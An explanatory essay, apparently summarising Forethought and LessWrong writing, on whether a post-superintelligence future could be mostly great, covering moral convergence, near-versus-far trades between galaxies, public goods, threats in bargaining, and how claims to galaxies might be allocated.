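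Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. They would help less when people start from different values or, as politicians do, choose advisers who already share their views. Greater wealth might not make people much more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

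The essay's main argument covers two possibilities about ethics. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, careful thinkers might discover them, but the truths could be so strange that few people would want to follow them. If there are no such truths, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which of a vast range of possible experiences contain the most of it.

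This argument depends on the target being narrow. If the target is broad, as on an "easygoing" view of value, rough agreement would be enough. If it is narrow, as on a "fussy" view, Forethought thinks the best hope is that a minority cares about what is really good and can trade for most of what it wants. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised the estimate to between 5% and 10% after considering arguments of this kind.

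### A trade between near and far

Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each side would have a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a trade of this kind. One party cares mainly about good lives near Earth, and the other cares mainly about scale. The first assigns 100 points to all the nearby resources and 1 point to all the distant ones, and the second assigns the reverse.

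| Division | Near party's score | Scale party's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each party gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| The near party gets everything nearby and the scale party everything distant | 100 | 100 |

The most either party could get is 101, so the trade gives both about 99% of what they want. The trade is also the solution under two standard theories of bargaining. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same proportion of its largest possible gain.

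The scale party can do well even if it starts with only 1% of all resources. Without trade, it would score 1.01 and the near party 99.99. Under Nash bargaining, the near party gets all the nearby resources and 49% of the distant ones, and scores 100.49. The scale party gets the other 51% of the distant resources and scores 51, just over half its maximum, which is a mostly-great future by its own standards. If the near party didn't value distant galaxies at all, the scale party would get all of them.

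*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such a division at about 5%. It multiplies four estimates: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of value have similar influence, 45% that they still want different resources by then, and 30% that the division lasts. A reader objects that some people's ideals are harmful by other people's standards. For example, one person may see wild nature as full of horrible suffering, while another sees life in a fully managed environment as torture. The author expects few such conflicts over nearby resources, but admits that two religions may want the same holy site.

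Trades between galaxies would also be hard to enforce. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, if Andy runs copies of Earl in return. From a distance, a computer running blissful minds might look like one running copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. Nightwatchmen could monitor both sides, though this would give them more to do and require more trust in them.

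### When both sides want every galaxy

The trade works because the two parties want different things. If both value every galaxy equally, neither has anything it can give up with little loss. They can still gain from hybrid goods, uses of resources that satisfy both at once, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two parties with a galaxy each can at most double their value this way. A hundredfold gain would need a single use of resources nearly ideal on a hundred different views.

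Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods may both want to fill the galaxies with temples, but no temple would satisfy both. Either might find it easier to trade with someone who cared mainly about the environment.

Members of a large group can all do much better by acting on a concern they share, even a weak one. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each of them values a galaxy full of simulations of themselves at 1, and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at only 0.001, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Each person gets a value of 1 if they all simulate themselves, but 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 if they all create flourishing civilisations.

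However, anyone who simulates themselves while all the others contribute gets slightly more, about 1,001. Everyone has the same incentive, and if they all follow it, each is back at 1. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can easily solve this problem. It tentatively favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. A lone dictator with the same preferences would spend everything on simulations.

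The result also depends on people's preferences. Some people spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good, whatever its price, and coordination would not make them spend more on the shared good. The shared good could also be worthless, since many people can agree on a mistaken ideal.

Without trade or a shared good, supporters of the correct view would get little more than their own share. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would control about a tenth of this group's resources. Even if they all held the correct view and used their share perfectly, the future would be worth only about 0.1 on a view where value is proportional to resources, unless others happened to produce something good.

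### Threats

When people care about something, others can put pressure on them by threatening it. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

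A threat that someone carries out has the same effect on value as a failed region full of suffering. If such threats used 1% of the resources in the worked example, the future would score about the same as in the table's right-hand column. Suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than happiness, which would make *k* larger than 1.

Forethought similarly concludes that if people carried out threats with even a small but meaningful share of all resources, a mostly-great future would be likely only on views that limit value, subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, and don't give bads much more weight than goods. If people could prevent threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on all views that limit value. It would still be doubtful on views where value is proportional to resources, because supporters of those views would find it hard to trade with others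 who also wanted all the resources.

Preventing threats may therefore be very valuable, even if it takes a lot of resources. Nobody knows how to do it reliably. Forethought says that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. It also doubts that every party would accept a legal system that ruled threats out. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people with good values might be less willing to make threats, and so gradually lose their resources to people who made them.

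### Who gets the galaxies

Every bargain also depends on who owns what at the start. In *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. People then receive equal claims on the reachable universe, under rules against slavery and torture. With 10 billion people and 20 billion galaxies, each person would get about two.

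Readers of *AI 2040* disagree about how valuable this would be. One objects that many claims would go to religious or secular fanatics, who would waste most of the potential value even if they tortured nobody. Another replies that the obvious alternative is a struggle over whose values win, and that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war. A third worries that believers would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, so that no argument could ever change their minds. If 30% of the regions in the worked example achieved only 10% of the best possible value instead of 90%, the total would fall from 0.85 to 0.62.

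*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to letting people sell their claims to galaxies. When Russia privatised state companies after the Soviet Union fell, ordinary citizens received shares, many sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control. Selling galaxies could be worse, because someone with a thousand galaxies might be able to live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The post suggests making the claims non-transferable. This would prevent a few people from buying up the universe, but would also block the trade between near and far, which requires most people to give up galaxies they hardly care about.

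Property claims made on Earth might also turn out to have no force. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that expecting property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. A reply to the paper argues that their survival is one of several possibilities, since AI systems may simply follow the rules their makers gave them.

If the claims do hold, an early division could become permanent even though it was made in ignorance. *Carving up the future* cites the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed to divide the non-Christian world within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus still believed he had reached Asia. Governments negotiating a treaty on AI might divide the galaxies just as quickly, knowing even less about what they were dividing.

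They could instead divide the galaxies in stages. The AI Futures Project's supplement on space suggests allocating 10% of resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. Later rounds could correct mistakes in earlier ones.
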